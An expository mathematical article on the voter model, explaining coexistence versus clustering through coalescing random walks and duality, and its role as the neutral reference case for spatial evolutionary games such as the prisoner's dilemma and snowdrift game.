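# Coexistence in the voter model and its use as a reference for spatial evolutionary games

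## The voter model and the question of coexistence

The voter model is a random process on a graph, a set of sites with edges between some pairs. Each site holds one of two types, 0 or 1, and from time to time copies the type of a neighbour chosen at random. Probabilists study it as one of the simplest interacting particle systems, which are large collections of sites that each follow a random local rule. For evolutionary game theorists, it is the limit of their models when neither type has an advantage. The central mathematical question is whether both types can persist forever.

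### The copying rule

Take a connected graph in which every site has finitely many neighbours. Each site has its own clock, independent of all the others, which rings at rate 1: in a short time *dt* it rings with probability close to *dt*, so the average wait is one unit of time. When the clock at site *x* rings, *x* picks one of its neighbours, each with equal probability, and takes that neighbour's type. If the two already agree, nothing changes. A site *x* of the other type therefore flips to type *j* at rate

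$$f_j(x) = \frac{\text{number of neighbours of } x \text{ with type } j}{\text{number of neighbours of } x}.$$

*On the stationary measures of two variants of the voter model* (Astoquillca, 2024) defines the process in this general form. The standard setting is the integer lattice of dimension *d*, where each point with whole-number coordinates has the 2*d* nearest points as its neighbours. This lattice is a line for *d* = 1 and a square grid for *d* = 2. On the square grid, a 0 with three 1s next to it flips at rate 3/4, and a 0 with only 0s next to it cannot flip.

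In a more general version of the rule, from Jung's *The Noisy Voter-Exclusion Process*, *x* copies *y* at any rate *q*(*x*, *y*), as long as the total rate at each site stays below a fixed bound, so a site may copy distant sites or prefer some neighbours to others. Restricting the model to two types loses little generality, because grouping all types but one together turns a voter model with many types into a two-type voter model (*Dynamical noise sensitivity for the voter model*, 2021).

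Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury published the process in *Biometrika* in 1973 under the title *A Model for Spatial Conflict*. In their model, two evenly matched species compete for territory, and a site flips when the species on a neighbouring site invades it. Holley and Liggett (1975) arrived at the process independently in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*. They named it the voter model and, more importantly, gave a full account of its long-run behaviour. The name is a little misleading, since mathematicians were interested in the process mainly because it suits duality unusually well. Duality is a technique that turns questions about types into questions about random walks.

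What follows relies on two properties of the rule. Once every site holds the same type, no site changes again, and swapping all the 0s and 1s leaves the dynamics unchanged. Liggett (1997), in *Stochastic Models of Interacting Systems*, uses "voter model" for any process with these two properties and calls the copying rule the linear case, because its flip rate is a linear function of the neighbours' types. Most authors call the copying rule simply the voter model.

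### Fixation, clustering and coexistence

On a finite connected graph, one type eventually occupies every site with probability 1. This event is called *fixation*, and the time until it happens is the consensus time. Suppose the graph has *N* sites and both types are present. Because the graph is connected, some site of type 0 has a neighbour of type 1, and with positive probability the next clock to ring is at that site and it copies that neighbour. At most *N* − 1 such steps in a row turn every site to 1, so any mixed configuration has a positive chance of reaching consensus within the next unit of time. There are finitely many configurations, so the smallest of these chances is some *ε* > 0. The probability that both types survive for *n* units of time is then at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

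This argument fails on an infinite graph, because no finite number of copyings can convert infinitely many sites. If both types begin with infinitely many sites, the process does not reach consensus at any finite time. Each clock has probability e^(−*t*) of not having rung by time *t*, and the clocks are independent, so infinitely many of the original 0s and infinitely many of the original 1s have kept their initial type.

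On an infinite graph, the useful question is therefore what the configuration tends towards, which we describe using stationary distributions. A stationary distribution is a probability distribution over configurations such that, if the starting configuration is drawn from it, the configuration at every later time has the same distribution. The voter model always has two trivial ones, "all 0 with certainty" and "all 1 with certainty", along with mixtures of the two. *Coexistence* means that there is also a stationary distribution in which each type is present at infinitely many sites. *Clustering* means that, for any two sites and any starting configuration, the probability that the sites hold different types tends to zero over time.

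Under clustering, patches of a single type grow without limit, but neither type takes over the infinite lattice. Suppose each site starts as type 1 with probability *u*, independently. The probability that a given site holds type 1 changes at a rate equal to the average of that probability over its neighbours, minus its own value. All these probabilities start at *u*, so the difference is zero and they stay at *u* for ever. Clustering instead changes the correlation between sites. As the patches grow, the probability that any fixed window on the lattice lies inside a single patch approaches 1. In the limit, the window is all 1 with probability *u* and all 0 with probability 1 − *u*, which is a mixture of the two trivial distributions.

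Real populations are finite and eventually reach fixation, but coexistence in an infinite model can still be relevant to them. Liggett argues, for interacting systems in general, that a large finite system may behave like an infinite one for as long as anyone observes it, depending on how the relevant time scale compares with the size of the system. He judges that infinite models usually capture the essential features of large finite systems better than finite models do. For the voter model, it is therefore useful to know the consensus time on large finite graphs, since persistence that outlasts any observation is hard to distinguish from true coexistence.

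### Random walks that return and random walks that may not

Which of the two outcomes occurs on an infinite graph depends on whether two random walks on the graph are bound to meet. Site *x* last copied its type from a neighbour, which had earlier copied it from one of its own neighbours, and so on into the past. This path is the *lineage* of *x*. Each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour, at rate 1, so the lineage is a random walk. If the lineages of two sites meet, both sites got their type from the same source and must agree.

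A random walk is *recurrent* if it is certain to return to its starting point, and *transient* if it may never do so. The simple random walk on the integer lattice moves at each step to a nearest neighbour, with all neighbours equally likely. By Pólya's theorem, this walk is recurrent in dimensions 1 and 2 and transient in every higher dimension. *Pólya's Random Walk Theorem* (Novak, 2013) proves this by classical methods.

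A rough calculation shows why the walk is certain to return to its starting point in one and two dimensions but not in three or more. Let *r* be the probability that it ever returns. The walk starts afresh after each return, so the expected number of visits to the starting point, counting the first, is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which is finite exactly when *r* < 1. This number is also the sum, over all *n*, of the probability that the walk is at its starting point after *n* steps. By then it has typically moved a distance of about √*n*, so in *d* dimensions it is spread over roughly *n*^(*d*/2) sites, and the probability that it is at its starting point is of order *n*^(−*d*/2) (zero for odd *n*, which does not affect the conclusion). The sum of *n*^(−*d*/2) diverges for *d* = 1 and *d* = 2 and converges for *d* ≥ 3. In three dimensions the probability of return is about 0.34.

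Coexistence in the voter model depends on whether two random walkers are certain to meet. On the lattice, the difference between the positions of two independent walkers is itself a random walk, and the walkers meet when it is zero, so the result for two walkers follows from the result for one. Doyle and Snell leave this as an exercise in *Random Walks and Electric Networks*, where the reader shows that two walkers who start from the same point will certainly meet again in one or two dimensions but have a positive probability of never meeting again in three. This is why the voter model clusters on the lattice in one and two dimensions and has coexistence in three or more.

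### Games in a population

Neither type in the voter model receives a payoff, whereas evolutionary game theory starts from payoffs. In a game with two strategies, each player's payoff depends on its own strategy and its opponent's, so four numbers describe the game. The prisoner's dilemma appears below in the benefit-and-cost form used by Chen (2017) in *Wright-Fisher diffusions for evolutionary games with death-birth updating*, and the snowdrift game appears in the form used in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*.

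| Payoff to a player who… | cooperates with a cooperator | cooperates with a defector | defects against a cooperator | defects against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General game | α | β | γ | δ |
| Prisoner's dilemma (*b* > *c* > 0) | *b* − *c* | −*c* | *b* | 0 |
| Snowdrift game (*b* > *c* > 0) | *b* − *c*/2 | *b* − *c* | *b* | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the opponent a benefit *b*. Whatever the opponent does, defecting yields *c* more than cooperating, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. In the snowdrift game, a snowdrift stops a car with two people in it. Getting home is worth *b* to each, and clearing the road costs *c*, or *c*/2 each if both shovel. Each person does best by doing the opposite of the other, staying in the car if the other shovels and shovelling if the other stays in the car.

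How do such payoffs change a population? The classical answer assumes a well-mixed population, in which, as Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, put it, any two individuals interact with the same probability. Let *u* be the fraction of cooperators. A cooperator then earns α*u* + β(1 − *u*) on average and a defector γ*u* + δ(1 − *u*). Read payoff as a birth rate, and let each newborn replace a random member of the population. Births change *u* only when the newborn and the individual it replaces differ in strategy, and for an infinitely large population this gives the *replicator equation*

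$$\frac{du}{dt} = u(1-u)\Big[\big(\alpha u + \beta(1-u)\big) - \big(\gamma u + \delta(1-u)\big)\Big].$$

For the prisoner's dilemma the square bracket equals −*c* for every *u*, so cooperators die out however large the benefit *b* is. For the snowdrift game the bracket is positive when cooperators are rare and negative when they are common, so the population settles at *u* = (*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*/2). With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, two thirds of the population cooperate.

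In the snowdrift game, a well-mixed population can also keep both strategies, because the payoffs favour whichever is rare. The voter model has no such force, and both of its types persist only if the shape of the graph allows it. A game on a graph combines the two mechanisms, which helps make such games interesting and accounts for most of the difficulty in studying them.

### Selection strength and the two update rules

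In a game on a graph, each site holds a strategy and plays against its neighbours. Its payoff *P* sets its *fitness*, *F* = 1 + *wP*, where *w* ≥ 0 is the *selection strength*. Chen writes fitness as (1 − *w*) + *wP* and requires *w* to be small enough to keep it positive, since payoffs can be negative. This difference often doesn't matter, because if only ratios of fitness matter, the second form is the first with *w*/(1 − *w*) in place of *w*. Nowak and colleagues add up a site's payoffs from all its neighbours, while Chen averages them. On a graph where every site has *k* neighbours, that changes the meaning of a given value of *w* by a factor of *k*.

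Fitness acts through an update rule, and two are standard.

Under *death-birth updating*, each site falls vacant at rate 1, and a neighbour fills it with probability proportional to its fitness. Nowak and colleagues point out that this can also describe learning, in which an individual decides to reconsider its strategy and imitates a neighbour, preferring successful ones. Under *birth-death updating*, each site reproduces at a rate equal to its fitness, and the offspring replaces a randomly chosen neighbour. The order of events matters a great deal. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, stress that population structure can favour cooperation under death-birth updating but never does under birth-death updating.

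Written as a rate, death-birth updating switches site *x* to strategy *j* at rate

$$\frac{\sum_{y \sim x,\; y \text{ plays } j} F(y)}{\sum_{y \sim x} F(y)},$$

where *y* ~ *x* means that *y* is a neighbour of *x*. Now set *w* = 0. Every fitness equals 1, the numerator counts the neighbours of *x* that play *j*, and the denominator counts all its neighbours. The ratio is *f*ⱼ(*x*), the flip rate of the voter model.

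For small *w* one can go a step further, as Cox and Durrett (2015), in *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection*, do for games on lattices. To first order in *w* the rate is

$$f_j(x) + w\, f_j(x)\,\big(\bar P_j - \bar P\big),$$

where P̄ⱼ is the average payoff of those neighbours of *x* that play *j*, and P̄ is the average over all its neighbours. The correction looks just like the replicator equation, with the neighbourhood of *x* standing in for the whole population.

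Köppl, Lanchier and Mercer (2024) write out both sets of rates in *Evolutionary games on the lattice* to show that birth-death updating also reduces to the voter model at *w* = 0 on the lattice. The same holds on any graph whose sites all have the same number of neighbours, but not on other graphs. On a star with one hub joined to *N* − 1 outer sites, for example, each outer site reproduces at rate 1 when *w* = 0 and can only replace the hub. The hub is therefore replaced at rate *N* − 1, whereas in the voter model it updates at rate 1, like every other site. Death-birth updating avoids this problem, which is one reason it is more convenient for comparisons with the voter model.

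### Why the neutral case serves as the reference

Chen calls the process at *w* = 0 the "reference voter model", and most of the theory uses it as a reference. Because the game itself is hard to analyse, the usual approach is to compute a quantity in the voter model and then work out how a small *w* shifts it. The voter model is attractive, meaning that adding 1s to the starting configuration can never lead to fewer 1s later, and duality gives exact formulas for it. A game with *w* > 0 is generally not attractive, because an extra cooperator raises the payoff of a neighbouring defector, which may then capture a site that a cooperator would otherwise have taken. Exact fixation probabilities and consensus times also become difficult to compute.

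Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, describe evolutionary games as voter models in which payoffs influence copying. On a finite graph the death-birth game always ends in fixation, as the voter model does, so the natural measure is the probability that a given strategy takes over. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator at a random site takes over with a probability above the neutral value of 1/*N*. On an infinite lattice of three or more dimensions, the reference is the voter model's mixed stationary distribution, and the question is whether a slight payoff advantage, acting for a long time, pushes that mixture towards one strategy or holds it in place.

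Using the voter model as the reference assumes that no site is ever empty, because in both update rules a birth immediately follows every death. Köppl and colleagues regard this as unrealistic and start instead from the multitype contact process, in which sites can be vacant. When all payoffs are zero, their model reduces to that process rather than to the voter model.

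## Tracing types back in time: coalescing random walks

Two sites have the same type if their lineages have met, so any proof about coexistence needs a precise definition of a lineage and of how several lineages move together. The probabilist Theodore Harris provided both by inventing the graphical representation, a drawing of the voter model that David Griffeath developed further. The drawing contains all the randomness of the copying, and the starting types come in only at the end.

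### Drawing the copying events

Each ordered pair of neighbours (*x*, *y*) has its own clock, which rings at rate 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of neighbours of *x*. When the clock rings, *x* copies *y*. The clocks are Poisson, so rings in separate stretches of time are independent, and the wait for the next ring has the same exponential distribution however long ago the last one came. Together the *k* clocks of *x* ring at rate 1, and each ring is equally likely to come from any of them, which matches the copying rule of the voter model.

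We draw a vertical line for each site, with time running upwards from 0. Whenever the clock of (*x*, *y*) rings, we draw a horizontal arrow at that height from the line of *y* to the line of *x*, in the direction the type travels. To find the type of *x* at time *t*, we start on its line at height *t* and move down. Whenever we meet the tip of an arrow, we cross to its tail and continue down from there, ignoring arrows that leave the line we are on. The line we reach at height 0 belongs to the site whose starting type *x* holds at time *t*.

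Durrett (1981), in *An Introduction to Infinite Particle Systems*, describes the same rule as fluid flowing through pipes. Fluid enters at the bottom of every line whose site starts as type 1 and flows upwards. The arrows are pipes, and a dam at each arrow's tip blocks the copying site's line. The sites that are wet at height *t* are those of type 1. Cox and Durrett draw their arrows the other way, from the copying site to the copied one. The only difference is that a lineage then runs from tail to tip.

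On an infinite graph, infinitely many clocks ring in any time interval, so there is no first copying event from which to run the process forwards. Reading the drawing downwards also avoids this problem, because a downward path is affected only by arrows that point into the line it is on. These arrive at rate 1, so a path from height *t* meets a finite number of them, *t* on average.

The drawing does not depend on the types, so we can use the same drawing for every starting configuration. If we change some of the starting 0s to 1s, each site whose path ends at one of them becomes a 1 and every other site has the same type as before, which is why the voter model is attractive.

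### A ring of five sites

Capannoli and den Hollander (2024), in *Interacting particle systems on random graphs*, illustrate the method on a ring of eight sites, but five are enough to show how it works. Number the sites 1 to 5, so that site 1 has neighbours 2 and 5, and suppose that six clocks ring before time 1.5.

| Time | Copying event | Types of sites 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
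| 0 | (start) | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 copies 4 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 copies 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 copies 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 copies 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1.1 | 4 copies 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1.3 | 1 copies 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |

The last column comes from running the process forwards. The lineages give the same answer from the middle column and the starting types alone. Follow sites 1, 4 and 5 down from time 1.5:

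- **Site 1.** It copied site 2 at time 1.3, so its lineage moves to 2. Site 2 had copied 3 at time 0.7, and site 3 had copied 4 at time 0.2. The lineage ends at site 4, which started as type 1.
- **Site 4.** It copied site 3 at time 1.1, so its lineage waits at 3. There the lineage of site 1 joins it at time 0.7. From then on the two are one path, which moves to site 4 at time 0.2 and stays there.
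- **Site 5.** It copied site 1 at time 0.9, and site 1 had copied site 5 at time 0.4. The lineage ends where it began, at site 5, which started as type 0. It never meets the other two.

So at time 1.5, sites 1 and 4 hold type 1 and site 5 holds type 0, as in the table. Lineages meet only if they are at the same site at the same time. The lineage of site 5 passed through site 1, but only between times 0.9 and 0.4, when the lineage that started from site 1 was already elsewhere, so the two did not meet.

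The starting types of sites 1, 2 and 3 have no effect on the result, since all five lineages end at site 4 or site 5. If sites 4 and 5 had both started as type 1, the whole ring would hold type 1 at time 1.5, even though the lineage of site 5 never met the others. Two sites always share a type if their lineages have met. Otherwise, they share a type only if their lineages end at sites that started with the same type.

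### Why lineages are coalescing random walks

The rings of a Poisson clock look the same statistically when time runs backwards. A lineage moving down the drawing therefore waits an exponential time with mean 1 for an arrow into its current site, then steps to a neighbour, with all neighbours equally likely. After each step it starts afresh, because the arrows lower down are independent of those it has already passed. It is a random walk that steps at rate 1. Write ξₜ(*x*) for the type of *x* at time *t*, and *X*ₛ(*x*) for the site that its lineage has reached *s* units of time earlier. The reading rule becomes

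$$\xi_t(x) = \xi_{t-s}\big(X_s(x)\big) \quad\text{for } 0 \le s \le t, \qquad\text{and in particular}\qquad \xi_t(x) = \xi_0\big(X_t(x)\big).$$

Two lineages at different sites depend on different clocks, so they move independently. When one steps onto the other's site, they follow the same arrows and never separate. The lineages are thus *coalescing random walks*, and their exact correspondence with the voter model is called *duality*.

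The correspondence holds for each fixed *t*, with the lineage followed down the drawing. If *t* increases, the place from which site *x* got its type does not move like a random walk. It stays the same until *x* next copies a neighbour, then switches to wherever that neighbour's type came from, which can be far away. On the ring, site 1's type at time 1.2 came from site 5, and its type at time 1.5 came from site 4. Durrett therefore replaces this process with the random walks, which have the same distribution at any single time.

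It is often enough to trace lineages back from a single time. Suppose that every site of a finite graph starts with a different type. All sites then agree at time *t* exactly when all the lineages traced back from time *t* have merged by time 0. Capannoli and den Hollander explain that the consensus time therefore has the same distribution as the time that random walks started from every site take to merge into one. With only two types, consensus can come sooner, because separate lineages may end at sites of the same type.

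### How often two sites disagree

Let each site start as type 1 with probability *u*, independently of the others and of the clocks. Take two sites *x* and *y* at time *t*. If their lineages have met, both sites have the same type. Otherwise the lineages end at two different sites, whose starting types are independent. One of these is a 1 and the other a 0 with probability *u*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *u*)*u*. Hence

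$$P\big(\xi_t(x) \ne \xi_t(y)\big) = 2u(1-u)\; P\big(\text{the lineages of } x \text{ and } y \text{ have not met within time } t\big).$$

The starting density and the shape of the graph enter the equation as separate factors, and only the factor for the graph changes with time. For other starting configurations the equation can fail, but the probability of disagreement is still at most the probability that the lineages have not met.

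The five-site ring gives a case that can be worked out by hand. Let *q*₁(*t*) and *q*₂(*t*) be the probabilities that two lineages have not met within time *t* when they start at distance 1 and distance 2, the only distances possible. Each lineage steps at rate 1, so steps come at total rate 2. From distance 1, half the steps make the lineages meet and half take them to distance 2. From distance 2, half the steps take them to distance 1. The other half take them to distance 3 one way round the ring, which is distance 2 the other way. So

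$$q_1' = -2q_1 + q_2, \qquad q_2' = q_1 - q_2, \qquad q_1(0) = q_2(0) = 1.$$

The solution has *q*₁(1.5) ≈ 0.41. With *u* = 1/2, two neighbours disagree with probability 0.5 at the start and about 0.21 at time 1.5, so on average about one edge in five still joins different types. Both *q*₁ and *q*₂ continue to fall to zero because the graph is finite.

On an infinite graph the probability of not having met also falls with time, but its limit may be positive. Write *p*(*x*|*y*) for this limit, the probability that the lineages of *x* and *y* never meet. If *p*(*x*|*y*) > 0, the two sites can disagree however long the process runs. On the lattice, Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, states the result for the origin 0 and another site *x*. In the long run,

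$$P\big(0 \text{ has type } 1 \text{ and } x \text{ has type } 0\big) = p(0|x)\,u(1-u).$$

The factor 2 no longer appears because the formula now specifies which site holds which type. The long-run probabilities describe the *voter equilibrium* with density *u*, the stationary distribution in which each site is type 1 with probability *u* and nearby sites are correlated.

For neighbours on the three-dimensional lattice, *p*(0|*x*) is about 0.66. The difference between the two lineages is a random walk that starts one step from zero. A single walk is also one step from its starting point after its first jump, and it returns with probability 0.34. The difference walk jumps at rate 2 instead of 1, but its speed does not affect whether it ever reaches zero. In the voter equilibrium with *u* = 1/2, neighbours therefore disagree about a third of the time, compared with half the time for independent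 sites.

### Three sites and more

In games, a site's payoff depends on its neighbours' types, so the chance that a site switches strategy involves at least three sites at once. The notation extends to three or more sites, with a comma joining lineages that merge and a bar separating lineages that never meet. Thus *p*(0|*x*,*y*) is the probability that the lineages of *x* and *y* merge without ever meeting that of 0, and *p*(0|*x*|*y*) is the probability that all three stay apart. In the ring example, the lineages of sites 1, 4 and 5 had the pattern 5|1,4 when they reached the start.

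When is site 0 of type 1 while *x* and *y* are both of type 0? The lineage of 0 must not meet either of the others. If all three stay apart, they need one starting 1 and two starting 0s. If *x* and *y* merge, one starting 0 does for both. The long-run probability is therefore

$$u(1-u)\,\big[\,p(0|x,y) + (1-u)\,p(0|x|y)\,\big].$$

The probabilities for different patterns are linked. If the lineages of *x* and *y* never meet, then the lineage of a third site *z* merges with that of *x*, with that of *y*, or with neither:

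$$p(x|y) = p(x,z|y) + p(x|y,z) + p(x|y|z).$$

Durrett uses this to cut down the number of unknowns. Let *v* be a random neighbour of 0, and let *v*′ be a random neighbour of *v*, which may be 0 itself. The sites 0 and *v* are neighbours, and so are *v* and *v*′, so both pairs have the same probability of never meeting. The pair 0 and *v*′ has it too, because a difference walk that starts at *v* and has not yet reached zero is at a site distributed like *v*′ after one more step. Applying the identity to each of the three pairs shows that the three patterns with exactly one merger are equally likely. It follows that

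$$p(0|v) = 2\,p(0|v,v') + p(0|v|v').$$

Three walks cannot be reduced to one by taking differences, as two can, so Durrett uses simulation for the last term. In Yuan Zhang's simulations on the three-dimensional lattice, *p*(0|*v*|*v*′) is between 0.32 and 0.33, which makes *p*(0|*v*,*v*′) about 0.17. With *u* = 1/2, the probability that 0 has type 1 while *v* and *v*′ have type 0 is then about 0.08, compared with 0.125 if the sites were independent.

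The same reasoning works for any finite set of sites. All of them have type 1 at time *t* exactly when every lineage ends at a starting 1. This has probability *E*[*u*^*K*], where *K* is the number of separate lineages left after time *t* and *E* denotes the average over the drawing. *Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations* (Cox, Durrett and Perkins, 2013) gives the general formula for the voter equilibrium. The probability that the sites in a set *A* are all 1 and those in a set *B* are all 0 is the sum, over all *j* and *k*, of *u*^*j*(1 − *u*)^*k* times the probability that the lineages from *A* merge into *j*, those from *B* merge into *k*, and no lineage from *A* meets one from *B*. This sum is a polynomial in *u* whose coefficients depend only on random walks.

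### One earlier site, and what payoffs change

These formulas all depend on the fact that a site's type comes from exactly one site at any earlier time. The flip rate *f*ⱼ(*x*) is the probability that one randomly drawn neighbour has type *j*, so an update requires the type of only one neighbour. Durrett stresses in *Ten Lectures on Particle Systems* that the conclusions for the voter model depend on the linearity of these rates and that nonlinear rates can lead to quite different behaviour.

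Lineages in the voter model never branch, so their number can only fall as we trace them back. Durrett singles out this property as important for solving the model. Duality alone does not make a model solvable. The contact process, a model of infection in which infected sites recover at rate 1 and healthy sites catch the infection from infected neighbours, also has a graphical representation and a dual. But a site in this process is infected if any one of several backward paths leads to an infected site, so the paths multiply as they go back. The original duality theorem of Holley and Liggett likewise paired a class of infinite systems with a type of branching process. Durrett notes that even the basic contact process took various people six years of work.

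Once payoffs affect reproduction, the arrows can no longer be drawn without knowing the types. Under death-birth updating with *w* > 0, the clocks still determine when a site falls vacant, but the types around it affect which neighbour fills it. Consider the prisoner's dilemma on the five-site ring with *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.1, where a site's payoff is the average over its two neighbours. Site 1, a defector, falls vacant. Site 2 is a cooperator, and sites 4 and 5 are defectors. If site 3 cooperates, site 2 has payoff 0.5 and fitness 1.05. Site 5 has fitness 1, so site 1 copies site 2 with probability 1.05/2.05 ≈ 0.51. If site 3 defects, site 2 has fitness 0.9 and the probability is 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47. The arrow into site 1 therefore depends on the type of site 3.

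With weak selection, we can still draw most arrows in advance. We attach a random number between 0 and 1 to each vacancy. When site 1 becomes vacant, it copies site 2 if the number is below the probability of copying site 2, and copies site 5 otherwise. Fitness in this game lies between 0.9 and 1.3, so that probability always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Site 1 therefore copies site 2 if the number is below 0.4 and site 5 if it is above 0.6, whatever the types are. The types matter only for the remaining fifth of vacancies. For those, we need the types of site 1, its neighbours and their neighbours, which on this ring are all five sites, and we have to trace each of them back in time.

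The undecided fraction is proportional to *w*, so for small *w* a lineage behaves as a random walk for a long time before tracing it requires the types at extra sites. Durrett uses the name *influence set* for the sites whose earlier types determine the present one. This set grows when extra sites are added and shrinks when lineages meet. The exact formulas no longer apply, because the number of lineages can now rise, and the types at their ends still have to be combined, event by event, to give the type of the starting site.

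## Why dimension decides coexistence on the lattice

At *w* = 0, each site's ancestry traces back along a single random walk, so whether both types persist on an infinite lattice depends only on whether two such walks are certain to meet. Clifford and Sudbury showed in 1973 that both types can persist in three dimensions but not in two. Two years later, Holley and Liggett proved a more general version and identified every stationary distribution.

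### The theorem and its proof

Let each site *x* of the *d*-dimensional lattice copy the site *x* + *y* with probability *p*(*y*) when its clock rings. The probabilities are the same for every *x*, and chains of copying can link any two sites. Under nearest-neighbour copying, each of the 2*d* nearest sites has probability 1/(2*d*). Until two lineages meet, the difference between their positions is a random walk that jumps at rate 2. A step of *y* by one lineage changes the difference exactly as a step of −*y* by the other does, so a step of the difference walk equals *y* with probability

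$$\tfrac12\big[p(y)+p(-y)\big].$$

Durrett states Holley and Liggett's theorem in terms of this walk:

- If the difference walk is recurrent, the only stationary distributions are "all 0", "all 1" and mixtures of the two, and the model clusters.
- If the difference walk is transient, there is a stationary distribution for every density *u* between 0 and 1, and both types are present in it at infinitely many sites.

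With nearest-neighbour copying, Pólya's theorem then gives clustering for *d* = 1 and *d* = 2 and coexistence for every larger *d*.

Coexistence depends on the difference walk between two lineages, which can be recurrent even when each lineage is transient. Suppose that every site on a line copies only its right-hand neighbour. Each lineage moves only to the right and never returns, so it is transient. But the gap between two lineages grows or shrinks by one with equal probability, so they are certain to meet, and the model clusters.

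In the recurrent case, two sites can differ at time *t* only if their lineages have not met, and the probability of that tends to zero from any starting configuration. A finite window contains finitely many pairs of sites, so the probability that all its sites agree tends to 1. Under a stationary distribution, the probability that two given sites differ is constant in time, and since it also tends to zero, it must be zero. All sites therefore agree with probability 1, so the only stationary distributions are "all 0", "all 1" and their mixtures.

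In the transient case, suppose each site independently starts as type 1 with probability *u*. For a finite set of sites *B*, let *K*ₜ be the number of separate lineages that remain after tracing *B* back for a time *t*. All the sites in *B* hold type 0 at time *t* with probability *E*[(1 − *u*)^*K*ₜ]. Since *K*ₜ can only fall and never drops below 1, it settles at some final value *K*, and the probability converges to *E*[(1 − *u*)^*K*]. These limits for all finite sets *B* determine the limiting probability of every pattern of 0s and 1s on every finite window, so the distribution of the configuration converges to a limit *ν*ᵤ. Running the process for a further time *s* turns the distribution at time *t* into the one at time *t* + *s*, which has the same limit, so *ν*ᵤ is stationary.

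We still have to show that a configuration drawn from *ν*ᵤ almost surely has infinitely many sites of each type. Fix a box of any size and choose *k* sites outside it. In the transient case, the chance that the lineages of two sites ever meet tends to zero as the distance between the sites grows. If the *k* sites are far enough apart, their lineages stay separate with probability close to 1, and all *k* sites hold type 0 with probability close to (1 − *u*)^*k*. The probability that there are no 1s outside the box is then at most (1 − *u*)^*k* for every *k*, so it is zero. The same argument with *u*^*k* covers the 0s.

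### Copying over long distances

The steps of the difference walk are symmetric, so it has no drift. By a classical theorem of Chung and Fuchs, such a walk is recurrent on a line if its average step length is finite, and on a square grid if its average *squared* step length is finite. In three or more dimensions, every walk that can reach the whole lattice is transient, whatever its step lengths. Local copying therefore allows coexistence in the same dimensions as nearest-neighbour copying, but long-range copying can also allow it in one or two dimensions.

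Suppose a site copies another at distance *r* with probability proportional to *r*^(−*a*). These probabilities have a finite sum on the infinite lattice only if *a* > *d*. For *a* < *d* + 2, the average squared step is infinite and rare long jumps dominate the walk. The chance that a jump is longer than *R* is of order *R*^(−(*a* − *d*)), so the longest of *n* jumps is of order *n*^(1/(*a* − *d*)). After *n* steps, the walk could therefore be at any of roughly *n*^(*d*/(*a* − *d*)) sites, and its chance of being back at its starting point is about the reciprocal of that number. The sum of these chances over all *n* is finite, and the walk is therefore transient, when *a* < 2*d*.

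| Lattice | The model clusters if | Both types persist if |
|---|---|---|
| Line | *a* ≥ 2 | 1 < *a* < 2 |
| Square grid | *a* ≥ 4 | 2 < *a* < 4 |
| Three dimensions | never | *a* > 3 |

Corberi and Castellano (2023), in *Kinetics of the one-dimensional voter model with long-range interactions*, analysed the one-dimensional case in detail. For *a* > 3, patches of one type grow as √*t*, as they do with nearest-neighbour copying. For 2 < *a* < 3, the model still clusters, but patches grow more slowly, as *t*^((*a* − 2)/(*a* − 1)). For *a* < 2, an infinite line settles into a lasting mixture. They also class *a* = 2 as a lasting mixture, but the sum over *n* is then that of 1/*n*, which diverges, so two lineages are still certain to meet. Their own formula supports this, because the correlation between sites at distance *r* in the lasting mixture falls as *r*^(−(2 − *a*)), which is constant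 at *a* = 2.

When *a* is between 2 and 3, the patches are not solid. At *a* = 2.5 they grow as *t*^(1/3), while correlations extend over distances of order *t*^(2/3), because a single long-distance copy can put one type deep inside the other's territory. *One-dimensional Voter Model Interface Revisited* (2011) examines the same effect on a line that starts with only 1s left of the origin and only 0s right of it. If the copying distance has a finite moment of order slightly above three, the edges of the mixed zone move like a Brownian particle at large scales. With heavier tails this fails, because at exceptional times a few isolated 1s appear far inside the 0s. They are too few to affect the overall densities, which still follow a single moving boundary as long as the average squared copying distance is finite.

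In the long-range voter model, the probability of copying a site at distance *r* falls as *r*^(−*a*). On the square grid, *Ordering Kinetics of the two-dimensional voter model with long-range interactions* (2023) finds that the model behaves like the nearest-neighbour one for *a* > 4. In three dimensions, even nearest-neighbour copying does not produce clustering, and longer-range copying changes only the details of the mixed state. *Coarsening and metastability of the long-range voter model in three dimensions* (2024) finds that this state resembles the nearest-neighbour one for *a* > 5, apart from correlations at large distances, and depends on *a* between 3 and 5.

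### One equilibrium for each density

In three or more dimensions, the voter model has a whole family of equilibria, one for each density. Under nearest-neighbour copying, every mixed edge, one that joins a 1 to a 0, creates 1s as fast as it destroys them, so the expected density never changes. Because the mixture also survives in these dimensions, the population keeps whatever density it starts with. Capannoli and den Hollander call the family remarkable because the voter model has no parameter that could produce it.

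Holley and Liggett also proved that in the transient case every stationary distribution is one of the *ν*ᵤ or a mixture of them. Durrett's outline of the proof starts with any stationary distribution and considers *k* sites that are far apart. As the distances between the sites grow, the probability that all *k* hold type 0 tends to a number that depends only on *k*. For every *k*, we would get the same number by drawing a density *u* at random and then making each site type 1 with probability *u*, independently. The distribution of this random density gives the weight of each *ν*ᵤ in the mixture. The *ν*ᵤ are *extremal*, meaning that none is a mixture of other stationary distributions. In one and two dimensions, only "all 0" and "all 1" are extremal.

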